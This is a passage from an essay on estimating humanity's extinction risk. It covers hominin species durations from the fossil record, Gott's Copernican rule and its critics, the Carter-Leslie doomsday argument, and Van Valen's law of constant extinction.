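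*Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years and *Homo habilis* about 700,000, according to Snyder-Beattie and colleagues. Van Holstein and Foley (2024), in *Diversity-dependent speciation and extinction in hominins*, re-estimated these spans by applying the program PyRate to 385 fossil finds. They ran it once assuming that the chance of preservation varies over time, and once assuming that it varies over a species' life. On average, their estimates put the origin of a species 370,000 to 490,000 years earlier than the published dates and its extinction 150,000 to 270,000 years later. Depending on the assumption, *H. habilis* lasted 1.3 or 1.7 million years and *H. erectus* 2.1 or 2.3 million. They estimate that *H. sapiens* arose about 320,000 years ago, close to the age of the Moroccan fossils.

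Such a model can extend a species' dates well beyond the fossil evidence, as it does for Neanderthals. Their published range is only 90,000 years, which is surely too short, since people at Sima de los Huesos in Spain already carried DNA from the Neanderthal line at least 300,000 years ago. In van Holstein and Foley's model, Neanderthals last about 830,000 years and survive until about 10,000 years ago, some 30,000 years after their last known fossils, even though Europe is among the most thoroughly searched places on Earth.

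| Species counted | Average duration (years) | Chance of extinction per century |
|---|---|---|
| All named hominins, published dates | 430,000 | 1 in 4,300 |
| Without *H. sapiens* and single-site species | 500,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| The same, with doubtful species merged | 620,000 | 1 in 6,200 |
| The same, allowing for dating errors | 970,000 | 1 in 9,700 |
| 16 extinct species in van Holstein and Foley's models | 1.0 to 1.3 million | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 13,000 |

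Even the last row gives a risk two to four times as high as the best estimates for mammals in general. Hominins may have been more fragile than other mammals, but anthropologists may also have split them into too many species, as specialists may have done with gophers. Anthropologists nearly doubled the number of named hominin species in the 25 years before Robinson and colleagues wrote.

Pseudoextinction may account for more of it. In *Phylogeny, ancestors, and anagenesis in the hominin fossil record*, Parins-Fukuchi, Greiner and colleagues (2019) reconstruct a family tree in which *Homo antecessor* is the ancestor of *H. heidelbergensis*, which is the ancestor of Neanderthals and us. If each species turned wholly into its successors, neither *H. antecessor* nor *H. heidelbergensis* died out. The same tree makes *Australopithecus anamensis* the ancestor of *A. afarensis*, the species of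 the Lucy skeleton. Van Holstein and Foley's dates for these two species overlap by several hundred thousand years. If those dates are right, *A. afarensis* branched off from *A. anamensis*, which later went truly extinct.

### Whether our species drove others extinct

Neanderthals vanished about 40,000 years ago. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* dates the arrival of modern humans in Europe to more than 45,000 years ago and estimates that the two groups overlapped for at least 5,000 years. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think our lineage likely drove some other hominins extinct. They cite a 2008 paper, *Neanderthal extinction by competitive exclusion*. Competitive exclusion is the displacement of one group by a rival for the same resources.

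Van Holstein and Foley found a statistical pattern that fits this. In many groups of animals, extinction speeds up as species multiply and compete, but in *Homo* the extinction rate was lower when there were more species. They suggest that innovative species each replaced several others at about the same time, with *H. erectus* replacing the early forms of *Homo* and *H. sapiens* the late ones. A change in climate that killed several species together could leave the same pattern, and their model did not include climate. They doubt that climate is the whole explanation, because the extinctions came both before and after major cold spells. But the data cover only seven species of *Homo*, and the result is much weaker with the published dates than with the modelled ones.

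Neanderthals may also have been vulnerable before modern humans arrived. *Archaeogenetic insights into the demographic history of Late Neanderthals* finds that the main maternal line of the late Neanderthals began to diversify about 65,000 years ago, after more than 30,000 years without any new branches. That would fit a population that had shrunk to a remnant and then spread again. *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* reports that several individuals from the region were genetically closer to one another than to a Neanderthal from Croatia. Small regional groups are easier to displace and more likely to die out by chance.

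The evidence is thinner for earlier hominins. According to *What the eastern African stone tool evidence tells us*, the australopithecines disappeared from eastern Africa around 1.9 million years ago with no visible effect on the tool record.

If competition with other hominins caused many of these extinctions, the rates in the table overstate the natural risk to us, because no other human species is left to displace ours.

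### What would count as the end of humanity

Neanderthals are hard to classify if extinction means that every member of a species died and left no descendants. They are generally considered extinct, but people outside Africa carry Neanderthal DNA from interbreeding about 45,000 to 49,000 years ago, so some Neanderthals have billions of living descendants. Palaeontologists count a species as extinct when no population with its distinctive traits remains, even if some of its members have living descendants.

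Reich hypothesizes that Neanderthals originated when early modern humans expanded into Europe with new stone tools between 400,000 and 250,000 years ago. The newcomers would have had children with local people at every step of their advance, until about 95% of their descendants' ancestry was local. In Reich's simulations, the local groups disappear as separate populations but most of their genes survive. Reich presents this as evidence that the process is possible, not that it happened. If it did, there is no clear answer to which of the two populations died out.

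The same difficulty would arise if humans evolved into a new species. If everyone changed together, that would be a pseudoextinction. If a distant settlement became a separate species and everyone else then died, palaeontologists would record a true extinction of *Homo sapiens*. Neither case would be human extinction as defined here, because descendants would survive. The extinction rate of fossil species therefore overstates the risk that humanity leaves no descendants, even when pseudoextinctions are excluded.

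Humans might also make their own successors. Children with heavily edited genomes would still be descendants, so if they gradually replaced unedited people, the change would resemble evolution into a new species, except that it could happen within a few generations. If people instead stopped having children and thinking machines carried on their work, humanity would be extinct once the last person died, even if nobody had died early. It might still survive in Bostrom's broader sense of humanity, which includes intelligent life that originated on Earth. Whether this would be a catastrophe depends on what the machines were like and whether people had chosen it. Palaeontologists know of no species that made its own successor, so the fossil rates don't cover this outcome.

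## The Copernican estimate from present age

In 1993 the Princeton astrophysicist J. Richard Gott published a method in *Nature* that estimates how long humanity will last from its present age alone, without the fossil estimates' data on other species. *A grim reckoning* (Gott, 1997) traces the method to Gott's holiday visit to the Berlin Wall in 1969, when the wall was eight years old. The visit was not timed to the wall's construction or demolition, so it was equally likely to come at any point in the wall's existence, and there was a 50% chance that it came in the middle half. At the start of the middle half, a quarter of the wall's life is over, so the remaining time is three times its age. At the end, three quarters are over, so the remaining time is a third of its age. Gott therefore gave the wall a 50% chance of lasting between 2⅔ and 24 more years. It came down 20 years after the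 visit.

### From a random moment to a forecast

The argument applies to anything that begins and ends and that people can observe only in between. It rests on the temporal Copernican principle, the assumption that we do not observe a thing at a special moment in its lifetime. Astronomers since Copernicus have done well by assuming that our place in space is ordinary, and Gott assumes the same about our place in time. If the moment is ordinary, the share of the lifetime already passed is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1.

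Call the present age t and the total lifetime T, so that the share already passed is r = t/T. The remaining time, T − t, equals t(1/r − 1). For the remaining time to be at least Y times the present age, r must be no more than 1/(1 + Y). Since r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance of this is also 1/(1 + Y):

P(remaining time ≥ Y × t) = 1/(1 + Y)

Gott's rule gives anything an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has, and one chance in ten of lasting at least another nine times its present age. For a 95% forecast, Gott cuts off the first and last 2.5% (1/40) of the lifetime. When 1/40 of the lifetime has passed, the future is 39 times as long as the past, and when 39/40 has passed, it is 1/39 as long. The remaining time therefore has a 95% chance of lying between 1/39 and 39 times the present age.

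Gott would not apply the formula to a marriage at the wedding, because the guests have come to see it begin, or to the universe, because observers appeared only long after it began. Monton and Roush (2001), in *Gott's Doomsday Argument*, object that the argument also assumes, illegitimately, that humanity will not last for ever. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, defends this kind of assumption with the example of the musical *Cats*. If *Cats* ran for ever, nearly everyone who ever saw it would find it almost as old as the universe, so those of us who saw it in its early years would be very unusual. But this defence relies on the Copernican principle itself, so it will persuade only people who already accept that principle.

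### *Homo sapiens* and the average mammal

Gott puts the age of *Homo sapiens* at 200,000 years. Dividing and multiplying that age by 39 gives a 95% chance that our species will last between about 5,100 and 7.8 million more years. The Moroccan fossils suggest an age of about 300,000 years, which gives limits of about 7,700 and 11.7 million years.

Gott compares the Copernican estimate with a forecast based on other mammals. If mammal species last 2 million years on average and their extinction hazard is constant, 2.5% of them die out within the next 50,000 years and 2.5% survive for more than another 7.4 million years. Gott finds the similarity between the two intervals sobering, because the Copernican estimate does not assume that humans are typical mammals.

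The upper limits agree, however, only because our age happens to be about a tenth of the average mammal duration. For a species 20,000 years old, Gott's upper limit would be 780,000 years, while the mammal limit would still be 7.4 million. At our actual age, the lower limits differ by a factor of ten, and so do the risks over any period people might plan for.

| Time from now | Chance of extinction by then, Gott's rule (age 200,000 years) | Chance of extinction by then, constant hazard (mean 2 million years) |
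|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| 10,000 years | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 200,000 years | 50% | 9.5% |
| 1.4 million years | 87.5% | 50% |
| 10 million years | 98.0% | 99.3% |

The median remaining time is 200,000 years under Gott's rule and about 1.4 million years under the mammal model. Gott's rule gives a 1 in 2,000 risk of extinction in the next century, which corresponds to 5 E/MSY. That is almost three times the highest of the fossil rates for mammals, 1.8 E/MSY. Very long survival is still more likely under Gott's rule than under the mammal model, because the annual risk it implies falls as the species ages, from 1 in 200,000 now to 1 in 400,000 if humanity reaches twice its present age.

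### What the successful forecasts test

Gott tested the argument on the 44 plays and musicals that were running on and off Broadway on 27 May 1993, the day *Nature* published it. He recorded how long each had been open. By 2007, 40 had closed, all within the 95% limits, and the other four had passed their lower limits. *Marisol* had been open for 7 days and ran for 10 more, while *Cats* had been open for 3,885 days and ran for another 2,663.

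Gott also checked the formula against the 313 heads of state and government in power on that day. Of the 312 settled cases, it was right in 295 and wrong in 17, a success rate of 94.55%, assuming that nobody stays in office past the age of 100. A perfectly calibrated 95% forecast would have been wrong in about 16.

These results are less impressive than they look because the intervals are so wide, with an upper limit always 1,521 times the lower one. When President Bill Clinton had been in office for 127 days, the forecast was that he would stay for between 3 and 4,953 more. A forecast based on the terms of earlier presidents gave 72 to 4,295 days, and adding the constitutional rules and the chances of death, resignation and re-election narrowed this to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton left 2,795 days after the forecast. For Queen Elizabeth II, who had reigned for 15,086 days, the upper limit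 was about 1,600 more years, which no monarch could exceed.

Gott replies that a forecast can be rough and still correct. If a telescope locates an X-ray source within a one-degree box, that location is still correct after a better telescope narrows it to within half a degree.

But a high success rate across a group is little evidence that the forecast for any one member is good. Suppose every leader served exactly ten years. On a random date, about 95% of them would be between three months and nine years and nine months into their terms, so Gott's formula would score 95%. Yet anyone who knew the term length could name the day each leader would leave. The test confirms only that the date was unrelated to when the leaders took office.

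A better test is whether the rule works for young and old cases separately. In *The doomsday argument and the number of possible observers*, Olum collected the running times of Broadway shows that opened between 1970 and 1990. Runs of 50 to 100 days were the most common, and longer runs became steadily rarer, roughly as Gott's rule requires. This explains much of the rule's success with shows that had been open for some time. For a show four days old, however, the rule gives a 97.5% chance of closing within 156 days, and only 78% of such shows in Olum's data did. Gott's sample contained few shows that young, so the error hardly affected the score.

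### The missing prior

The assumption that we observe something at a random moment in its lifetime lets us assign probabilities to its present age, given its total lifetime. To forecast its total lifetime from its present age, we also need a prior, the probabilities we assign to different lifetimes before learning the age. In a 1994 letter to *Nature*, Buch pointed out that Gott had left out the prior.

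In the chapter *The Doomsday Argument*, Bostrom uses a plot to blow up Stonehenge to show that Gott's rule is unreliable when we have other information about how long something will last. Stonehenge is about 3,900 years old, but a conspirator who knows that the explosives are in the truck should not expect it to last as long as the rule suggests. Bostrom adds that we also have plenty of information about the dangers to humanity, so by the same reasoning the rule is no use for predicting human extinction.

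Gott replied to Buch by supplying a prior of the kind Harold Jeffreys had used to estimate the number of trams in an unfamiliar town. Jeffreys considered a traveller who arrives and sees a tram numbered 100. He used a prior proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of trams, and concluded that there was a 50% chance of 200 or more. For a lifetime T, a prior proportional to 1/T makes a lifetime of 10 to 100 years as probable as one of 1 million to 10 million years. The chance of observing something of lifetime T at one particular age is also proportional to 1/T. Multiplying the two gives a probability proportional to 1/T² for every lifetime longer than the present age t. After rescaling so that the probabilities add up to one, the chance that T is at least (1 + Y) times t is 1/(1 + Y), which is Gott's rule.

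The 1/T prior gives every factor of ten in lifetime the same probability, and there are infinitely many factors of ten, so the probabilities add up to infinity. Gott answered that the probabilities do add up to one once the age is known, and suggested cutting off the prior at some huge lifetime. Olum finds the cutoff no better. With Gott's recommended limit, a number of years written as 1 followed by five million zeros, the prior gives the Berlin Wall a one-in-a-million chance of lasting between one year and 100,000 years, which nobody believed when it was built in 1961.

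Gott also argues that all observers could adopt the 1/T prior and, taken together, be right as often as the Copernican principle requires. In *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, Monton and Kierland defend much of Gott's reasoning but call this argument circular as independent support for the principle.

### Indifference and ignorance

In another letter in the same issue of *Nature*, *Future prospects discussed*, Steven Goodman (1994) traced Gott's method to the principle of indifference, which holds that someone with no reason to prefer one possibility should treat them all as equally likely. In Goodman's example, a coin comes up heads on its first toss, and the principle can justify a probability of 2/3 for heads on the next toss, which most people find absurd.

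The 2/3 comes from treating every possible bias of the coin as equally likely at the start. This is absurd for an ordinary coin, which we know is close to fair, but much less strange for a device we know nothing about. The economist John Quiggin's main objection to Gott, in *Towards a survival analysis for the Copernicans* (2007), is that we almost certainly know something relevant to any interesting question, and with a single observation even a little prior knowledge strongly affects the answer.

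In *Against the Copernicans* (2007), the philosopher Brian Weatherson argues that the rule contradicts itself even where we know nothing else. Suppose play A has been running for 40 weeks and play B for 10. Gott's rule gives A an 80% chance and B a 50% chance of still running in 10 weeks. But the state of affairs in which both are running has also lasted 10 weeks, so the rule gives it a 50% chance of lasting another 10. Since B alone has the same chance, A must be certain to be running if B is, and nothing about the two plays justifies that.

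In the comments on the post, one reader replied that someone who sees both plays running cannot be at a random moment in A's run, because B must already have opened. Another answered that whether the rule works for A should not depend on whether someone else has noticed B.

The same conflict arises for humans. *Homo sapiens* is the only surviving species of its genus, so if it died out in the next century without descendants, the genus *Homo* would too. Gott's rule puts the risk of extinction in that century at 1 in 2,000 for the species, which is 200,000 years old, and 1 in 20,000 for the genus, which is two million years old. Gott could answer that only beings able to reason about their future count as observers, and that such beings have existed for about 200,000 years. The estimate would then depend on when our ancestors gained this ability, which cannot be determined from fossils.

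### When the age is known

The physicist Carlton Caves argues against the rule in *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (2000). He proves that it holds for anything we find in progress, whatever the prior, as long as we don't know its age, but it generally fails once we do.

Suppose that half of all species last one million years and half last three million, and that they begin at random times. The odds are 3 to 1 that a living species picked at random is a long-lasting one, because those species are around for three times as long. If the species turns out to be 500,000 years old, the odds fall back to 1 to 1, because a long-lasting species spends a third as large a share of its life near that age as a short-lived one does.

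Learning the age rules out lifetimes shorter than 500,000 years and changes nothing else. Every species in this example that reaches 500,000 years survives at least another 500,000, whereas Gott's rule gives a 50% chance of that.

Buch and Gott both multiplied the prior by 1/T, the chance of observing something at a particular age if it lasts for a total time T. Caves argues that they should also have multiplied it by T, because things that last longer are more likely to be in progress when we look. The two factors cancel, so the forecast depends only on the prior. The Berlin Wall is an example of the mistake. If Gott had not known when the wall went up, he could reasonably have assumed that he was seeing it at a random moment in its life. But he knew that it was eight years old, so he could no longer assume this.

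For Gott's rule to hold when the age is known, the prior on total duration T has to be proportional to 1/T². Under this prior, half of the things that reach any age go on to reach double that age, whether the age is a week or a million years. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, concludes that the rule is the best choice only when we can't identify any time scale for the thing. He calls the usual derivations of the rule wrong, but not the rule itself.

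Gott had already used the tram example to reply to the point about long-lasting things. People are more likely to live in large towns, so someone looking at a tram in their home town should give more weight to large numbers of trams. If they knew how town sizes vary, this weighting would cancel the other factor, as Buch and Caves say. But if they don't know the typical size of a town and apply Jeffreys's prior to it, the result for home towns is again proportional to 1/n.

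The calculation works, but it doesn't settle the disagreement. Gott applies the 1/T prior to things already known to be in progress, which is equivalent to applying Caves's 1/T² prior to all such things, in progress or not. Both sides therefore accept the rule for someone who has no idea how long such things last, but they disagree about how often anyone is in that position.

### Atoms, birthdays and dogs

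Caves gives several cases in which we do have an idea of how long something will last. In one, an excited atom with an average life of 20 minutes has already lasted 15 minutes. Gott's rule gives it a 1 in 5 chance of lasting another hour. But atoms decay at a constant rate, so the chance is e^(−3), or about 5%, regardless of the atom's age. Gott accepts this and says that the rule does not apply when the decay rate is known.

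In another example, a stranger at a party is celebrating a 50th birthday. The rule gives the stranger a 1 in 2 chance of reaching 100 and a 1 in 3 chance of reaching 150. In American life tables, only about 2% of newborns reach 100.

Gott's rule can conflict with what someone already knows about how long a process will last. A clear example is a prisoner who knows that poison gas will fill the room 30 minutes after a timer starts. When the timer has run for 20 minutes, Gott's rule gives a 2 in 3 chance of at least 10 more minutes, but the prisoner knows that exactly 10 remain.

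In 1993, when he was 46.3 years old, Gott applied the formula to himself and forecast that he would live another 1.2 to 1,806 years. He defends this use by citing world life tables and population figures, which he says show that the 95% forecast is right for 96% of all people alive that year. The success rate is highest for the middle-aged and lower for the very young and very old. This fits Caves's account, in which the formula works for a population of mixed ages but not for each person in it.

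In 1999 Caves asked people in his physics department about their pet dogs and listed 24, six of them older than ten. He offered Gott a bet on each of these six. Gott would pay $1,000 if the dog died before reaching twice its age, and Caves would pay $2,000 if it reached that age. By Gott's rule each dog had a 50% chance of doing so, which gave Gott an expected gain of $500 per bet, or $3,000 in total. (Caves's paper of 2000 gives $6,000, which the 2008 paper corrects.) By the same rule, Gott would have had an 11% chance of losing money overall. He declined, saying "I don't do bets". By 2008 all six dogs had died, and Caves would have won $6,000.

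Gott explained that the rule applies to a random dog or to all 24 together, not to dogs picked out for being old. He expected it to be right for at least 22 of the 24. Caves agrees, but questions whether the forecasts for the Berlin Wall, *Nature* and *Homo sapiens* can then stand, since each concerns an individual case of known age.

The Copernican estimate overstates humanity's near-term risk if 200,000 years is young for a species like ours, and understates it if 200,000 years is old. The fossil record suggests that it is young for a mammal, since the best estimates of average species duration are between 2.5 and 4 million years. With a constant hazard and a mean of 2 million years, about 90% of species that reach 200,000 years go on to reach 400,000. Gott replies that we have no such figures for intelligent species. He agrees that statistics on comparable cases are better where they exist,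 so the dispute depends on whether other mammals are comparable to us.

### The link to Laplace's rule

Pisaturo, in *Past Longevity as Evidence for the Future*, finds Gott's arguments flawed and contradictory but one of the conclusions plausible. Pisaturo also shows that this conclusion is mathematically equivalent to Laplace's rule of succession. After n centuries without extinction, Laplace's rule puts the chance of extinction in the next century at 1/(n + 2), so the chance of surviving it is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Multiplying the chances for m centuries in a row cancels all but two terms and leaves

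P(surviving m more centuries) = (n + 1)/(n + m + 1)

When n is large, this is almost exactly n/(n + m). If m is Y times n, that equals 1/(1 + Y), which is Gott's rule. For 2,000 centuries of human existence, the risk in the next century is 1/2,002. The ARCHES research agenda obtained a risk of about 1% from 100 centuries, which is also what Gott's rule would give for something 10,000 years old.

The equivalence makes the rule's assumptions easier to see. Laplace's rule starts by treating every chance of failure per trial, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. Goodman's 2/3 probability of heads on the second toss comes from the same rule, after one toss that landed heads. With centuries as trials, the rule gives a new species a 50% chance of extinction in its first century and, if it survives, a 33% chance in its second. Someone who knew nothing about new species would have no reason to make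 such a strong claim about them.

### Counting births instead of years

The physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie developed the related doomsday argument, which counts people instead of years. Bostrom explains it with two urns, one containing ten numbered balls and the other a million. Someone picks an urn by tossing a coin, draws a ball at random and gets number 7. The chance of drawing that ball is one in ten from the small urn and one in a million from the large one, so the urn is almost certainly the small one.

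Now replace the balls with people, numbered in the order of their births. About 60 billion humans had come into the world by the start of this century. Bostrom considers two possibilities for the total number who will ever live, 200 billion and 200 trillion, and starts with probabilities of 5% and 95%. If you could equally well have been any of these people, the chance of your being roughly the 60 billionth is a thousand times higher with the smaller total. The calculation is then

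(0.05 × 1,000)/(0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95) = 98%

So the chance that humanity ends after relatively few people have lived rises from 5% to about 98%. Leslie emphasises that this result depends on the starting estimate. Someone who starts at 1 in 10,000 ends up at only 9%.

Gott's rule uses a fixed prior, so it leaves no room for a personal starting estimate. The Carter-Leslie argument always shifts probability towards an earlier end, but Monton and Kierland note that Gott's rule can make a pessimist more hopeful. The rule gives humanity a one-in-six chance of lasting another million years.

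Counting births also changes the result of Gott's own method. A random person does not live at a random date, because population growth makes a late century much more likely than an early one. With 60 billion past births, the 95% interval is 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion future births. If the population levels out at 12 billion and people live for 80 years, there will be 150 million births a year, and Bostrom calculates a 75% chance that humanity will end within 1,200 years. On the same assumptions, the risk in the next century is 20%, which is 400 times the figure from applying Gott's rule to years.

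The argument does not necessarily mean that everyone will soon die. If the population shrinks, a limited number of births can be spread over millions of years. Our descendants might also change so much that they no longer count as the same kind of observer.

Pisaturo argues that the doomsday argument confuses future survival with total survival. Its formula needs a prior for the total number of humans, chosen without knowing how many have lived so far. But people's estimates of risks such as nuclear war or pandemics are about the future and are conditional on humanity having survived to the present.

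Olum objects instead that your existence is itself evidence that humanity will be numerous, since a larger total means more people for you to be. Suppose God tosses a coin and creates ten people if it lands heads and a thousand if it lands tails, each in a numbered room. You find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Leslie would say the probability of heads is 99%. In Olum's view, you should first think tails a hundred times as likely as heads, because it creates a hundred times as many people. Seeing your room number then brings the probability of heads back to 50%. The two adjustments also cancel for human extinction, leaving whatever risk we estimated before. The same cancellation occurs in Caves's argument about things in progress.

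Bostrom illustrates an awkward consequence of Olum's reasoning with a presumptuous philosopher. If two theories of the universe fit the evidence equally well and one predicts a trillion times as many observers, the philosopher can declare it a trillion times more likely without waiting for an experiment. Olum accepts this if the theories were equally plausible to begin with, but a theory that proposes an enormous universe might deserve a much lower starting probability. People who find the philosopher's conclusion absurd have a reason to reject Olum's answer to the doomsday argument.

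### The reference class of observers

In this debate, "reference class" means the group of observers from which you regard yourself as a random draw, not a group of species from which to take an extinction rate. Leslie thought we may define it more or less as we like, depending on whose future we want to predict. We could include descendants with three arms, or only people much like ourselves.

Bostrom shows that this leads to contradictions. Suppose the people who know that Crick and Watson discovered the structure of DNA will die out at exactly the same time as the human species, and you estimate a 25% chance that this will happen before 2100. You can treat yourself as a random human or as a random person who knows about Crick and Watson. You come much earlier in the second group than in the first, so the same reasoning gives two different probabilities for the same event. Leslie's remedy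 is to adjust the starting estimate to suit the class. Bostrom objects that 25% was your honest estimate of the risk, and choosing another class does not change it.

Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, try to remove the problem. (This is Jesse Goodman, not the critic of 1994.) They imagine a reasoner called Alice and calculate the probability that someone with exactly her memories exists and that she is the one drawn from all observers in the class. For the doomsday argument, the result is proportional to 1/N, where N is the total number of humans, as long as N is at least Alice's place in the order of births. This agrees with Carter and Leslie. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman reject the extra weight that Olum gives to large populations, because on its own it would let Alice conclude from her mere existence that life is common in the galaxy.

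They then compare two classes, *Homo sapiens* and the whole genus *Homo*. Moving from the species to the genus multiplies the result by the share of the genus that belongs to our species. If that share is also treated as unknown, Alice reaches the same conclusions about the size of the genus whichever group she imagines herself drawn from. A larger class also puts Alice later in the order of births, which makes the forecast for that class more optimistic. The forecasts are about different groups, so they need not conflict.

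Brewer and colleagues require the class to be at least as large as the group in question. By that standard, people who know about Crick and Watson are too small a class for a question about all humans, and Bostrom's contradiction does not arise. They offer intuitive arguments for this result and leave a formal theory for later work. They also describe the 1/N factor as modest, although it differs a thousandfold between totals of 200 billion and 200 trillion.

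Some people who reason this way will be badly wrong. For example, the last survivor of a worldwide calamity, counting backwards from the end, would conclude that few people had lived before. Brewer and colleagues accept this as the correct inference from unusual data, since any statistical method will sometimes mislead people whose evidence is untypical. They add that it would do little harm in practice, because the survivor would know a great deal about the past population. We know far less about the future population, so the 1/N factor influences our estimate more than it would the survivor's.

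## Whether a species' age predicts its remaining time

Under Gott's rule, a species ten times as old as another has about a tenth of the other's risk of dying out in the next century. If the extinction hazard is constant, two similar species face the same risk whatever their ages. Palaeontologists can test these predictions by checking whether species that were already old survived for longer afterwards than younger ones did.

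To study whether a species' age predicts its remaining time, paleontologists draw survivorship curves, which show how many species in a group survive to each age, measured from each species' own origin. Suppose 1,000 species reach an age of one million years and half of them are extinct by two million. The two theories predict different numbers of survivors after that.

| Age (million years) | Survivors, constant hazard | Survivors, Gott's rule |
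|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 500 | 500 |
| 3 | 250 | 333 |
| 4 | 125 | 250 |
| 8 | 8 | 125 |

With this constant hazard, the group loses half its members every million years, whereas under Gott's rule it loses half each time its age doubles. Constant hazard gives a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis. Gott's rule gives a curve that flattens out on that graph and becomes straight only if the age axis is logarithmic too. *Modelling the longevity of complex living systems* (2024) recommends plotting durations on both kinds of graph, and on ordinary axes, to see which gives the straightest line.

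### Van Valen's law and the Red Queen

In 1973 the evolutionary biologist Leigh Van Valen published survivorship curves for groups ranging from single-celled plankton to mammals. Most are close to straight on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis, which means that the risk of extinction stays roughly constant with age. Van Valen had wanted to show that the risk rises with age, according to *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis* (2017). *Science* rejected the paper, and Van Valen recalls in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves* (1979) that the one referee who believed he understood it expected the curves to flatten, which would mean that the risk falls with age.

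The result became known as the law of constant extinction. Within a group of ecologically similar species, genera or families, the chance of extinction does not depend on age, although that chance differs from group to group.

The law is surprising because natural selection adapts species to their surroundings, so we might expect a lineage to become safer with time. Van Valen proposed that this doesn't happen because other species make up much of those surroundings, and they evolve too. When a prey animal becomes faster, its predators need to become faster or hunt something else. Each species' improvements make life harder for others, so its surroundings deteriorate at a roughly constant rate and it gains no lasting advantage. Van Valen called this the Red Queen hypothesis, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that in her country people must keep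 running just to stay in the same place.

Fourteen years before Gott's article, Van Valen also warned against estimating a living species' total duration by doubling its present age, a shortcut that resembles Gott's rule. The shortcut relies on the fact that a random moment falls, on average, halfway through a lifetime. But very long durations are rarer than moderately long ones, so a species that is already old is more likely to be late in a moderately long life than early in a very long one, and doubling its age gives too high a figure. With a constant hazard and a mean duration of one million years, a species 5 million years old has an expected total duration of 6 million years, but doubling gives 10 million. For young species, doubling gives too low a figure. A species 200,000 years old has an expected total duration of 1.2 million years under the same assumptions, but doubling gives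 400,000.

### Sober's case against Gott

In *An Empirical Critique of Two Versions of the Doomsday Argument*, the philosopher Elliott Sober uses Van Valen's curves against Gott. He treats the assumption that we observe a species at a random moment in its life as an empirical claim. It implies that older living species will probably outlast younger ones, and Van Valen's evidence contradicts this. Sober doesn't insist that Van Valen is right. A species that evolves faster than its environment changes may become safer with age, and one that evolves more slowly may become less safe. Only evidence can tell us which is typical. Gott recommends his rule for cases where we have no data, but Sober expects most biologists to reply that we should go and collect some.

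Sober also argues that Gott's successful forecasts are weak evidence. Checking whether something ends within the 95% limits is like testing whether a coin is fair by seeing if 100 tosses give between 1 and 99 heads. The rule makes sharper predictions that Gott did not test. For example, it implies that one in forty 50-year-old repressive regimes will end within 1.3 years and one in forty will last more than another 1,950 years. Sober doubts that anywhere near one in forty last that long.

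Broadway shows do better. By the start of 2002, 38 of Gott's 44 shows had closed. A referee of Sober's paper worked out how far through its run each had been on the day of the forecast. Twenty were in the first half and 18 in the second, spread fairly evenly. This shows only that the forecast date was unrelated to the opening dates, so it doesn't support Sober's suggestion that Broadway shows may be a case where age predicts a longer future. The leaders who all serve exactly ten years would show the same even spread.

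Sober concedes that Van Valen's evidence concerns genera and families, not species, but this weakens the objection more than Sober allows. Raup (1975), in *Taxonomic survivorship curves and Van Valen's Law*, showed that a constant extinction rate among species should not produce a constant rate among genera, because a genus that has survived for a long time has usually branched into several species, and all of them must die out before it does. If species branch and die out independently at the same constant rate μ, a genus that starts with one species survives to age t with probability 1/(1 + μt). For old genera, this formula predicts almost exactly the same remaining time as Gott's rule.

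Straight curves for genera therefore need another explanation. Van Valen inferred that species in the same genus tend to die out together, and offered some evidence for this. But researchers need data on species to tell whether a single species' extinction risk changes with age.

Sober raises a similar objection to the Carter-Leslie doomsday argument, which treats you as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. No process placed us at random in human history, and Sober proposes a test of whether we should reason as if we had been placed that way. Suppose someone joined a coin collectors' society as a child and a philosophers' association as an adult. The two organisations are equally old and both still exist. If the argument is sound, Sober says, the one joined earlier should tend to end earlier. Sober sees no such tendency, but gives no figures to support this.

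### The two geysers

Monton and Kierland defend the idea that age is informative even without data. They imagine a visitor to Geyser Intergalactic Park who has no idea how long geysers spout. Signs show that one geyser has been spouting for ten minutes and another for years. The visitor would be amazed to arrive just in time to see the second geyser stop, but would not be surprised to see the first one stop. Someone who shares this reaction already expects the older geyser to keep spouting for longer.

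By Sober's standard, the visitor should make no forecast and find neither event more surprising. Monton and Kierland say this is hard to keep up in practice, though they don't call it irrational. They anticipate the reply that, for all the visitor knows, nearly every geyser lasts slightly longer than the old one has, and many began at about the same time. That would make it common to see an old geyser stop. They answer that this is only one possibility, and that the old geyser's end would be surprising under many others.

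They also point out that Gott does have one piece of data, the present age. Sober wants evidence for Gott's prior, but someone may need a forecast before data on comparable cases arrive.

Monton and Kierland argue that the prior determines whether age predicts remaining time, and in which direction. Someone who meets two couples, one married for weeks and the other for years, can reasonably expect the second marriage to last longer. But Gott's exact odds would be wrong, because everyone knows that marriages end within a human lifetime. For adults' own lifespans, greater age predicts less remaining time.

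The geyser example depends on the visitor not knowing roughly how long geysers last. If the visitor misread the sign, and the geyser has been spouting for ten years instead of ten minutes, the forecast should have the same numbers, but in years. We know more than this about species. A palaeontologist who learned that a mammal species was 200,000 days old, not 200,000 years, would not give it an even chance of vanishing within another 550 years, because mammal species rarely die out that quickly. The example shows that age can be informative to someone who knows nothing else, but not how much weight age deserves once we have fossils.

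### Tests on species

Later researchers have tested the law on species as well as genera, using methods that allow for gaps in the fossil record, and their results conflict. *Global extinction events and persistent age-dependency in sharks and rays* (Kocáková, Silvestro and colleagues, 2025) lists earlier findings for several groups.

| How extinction risk changes with age | Groups |
|---|---|
| Rises | Trilobites, conodonts (eel-like early vertebrates), North American mammals |
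| Falls | Ammonoids, bryozoans, rudists (extinct clams), carnivorous mammals, ruminants |
| Depends on the period | Graptolites (colonial plankton) |

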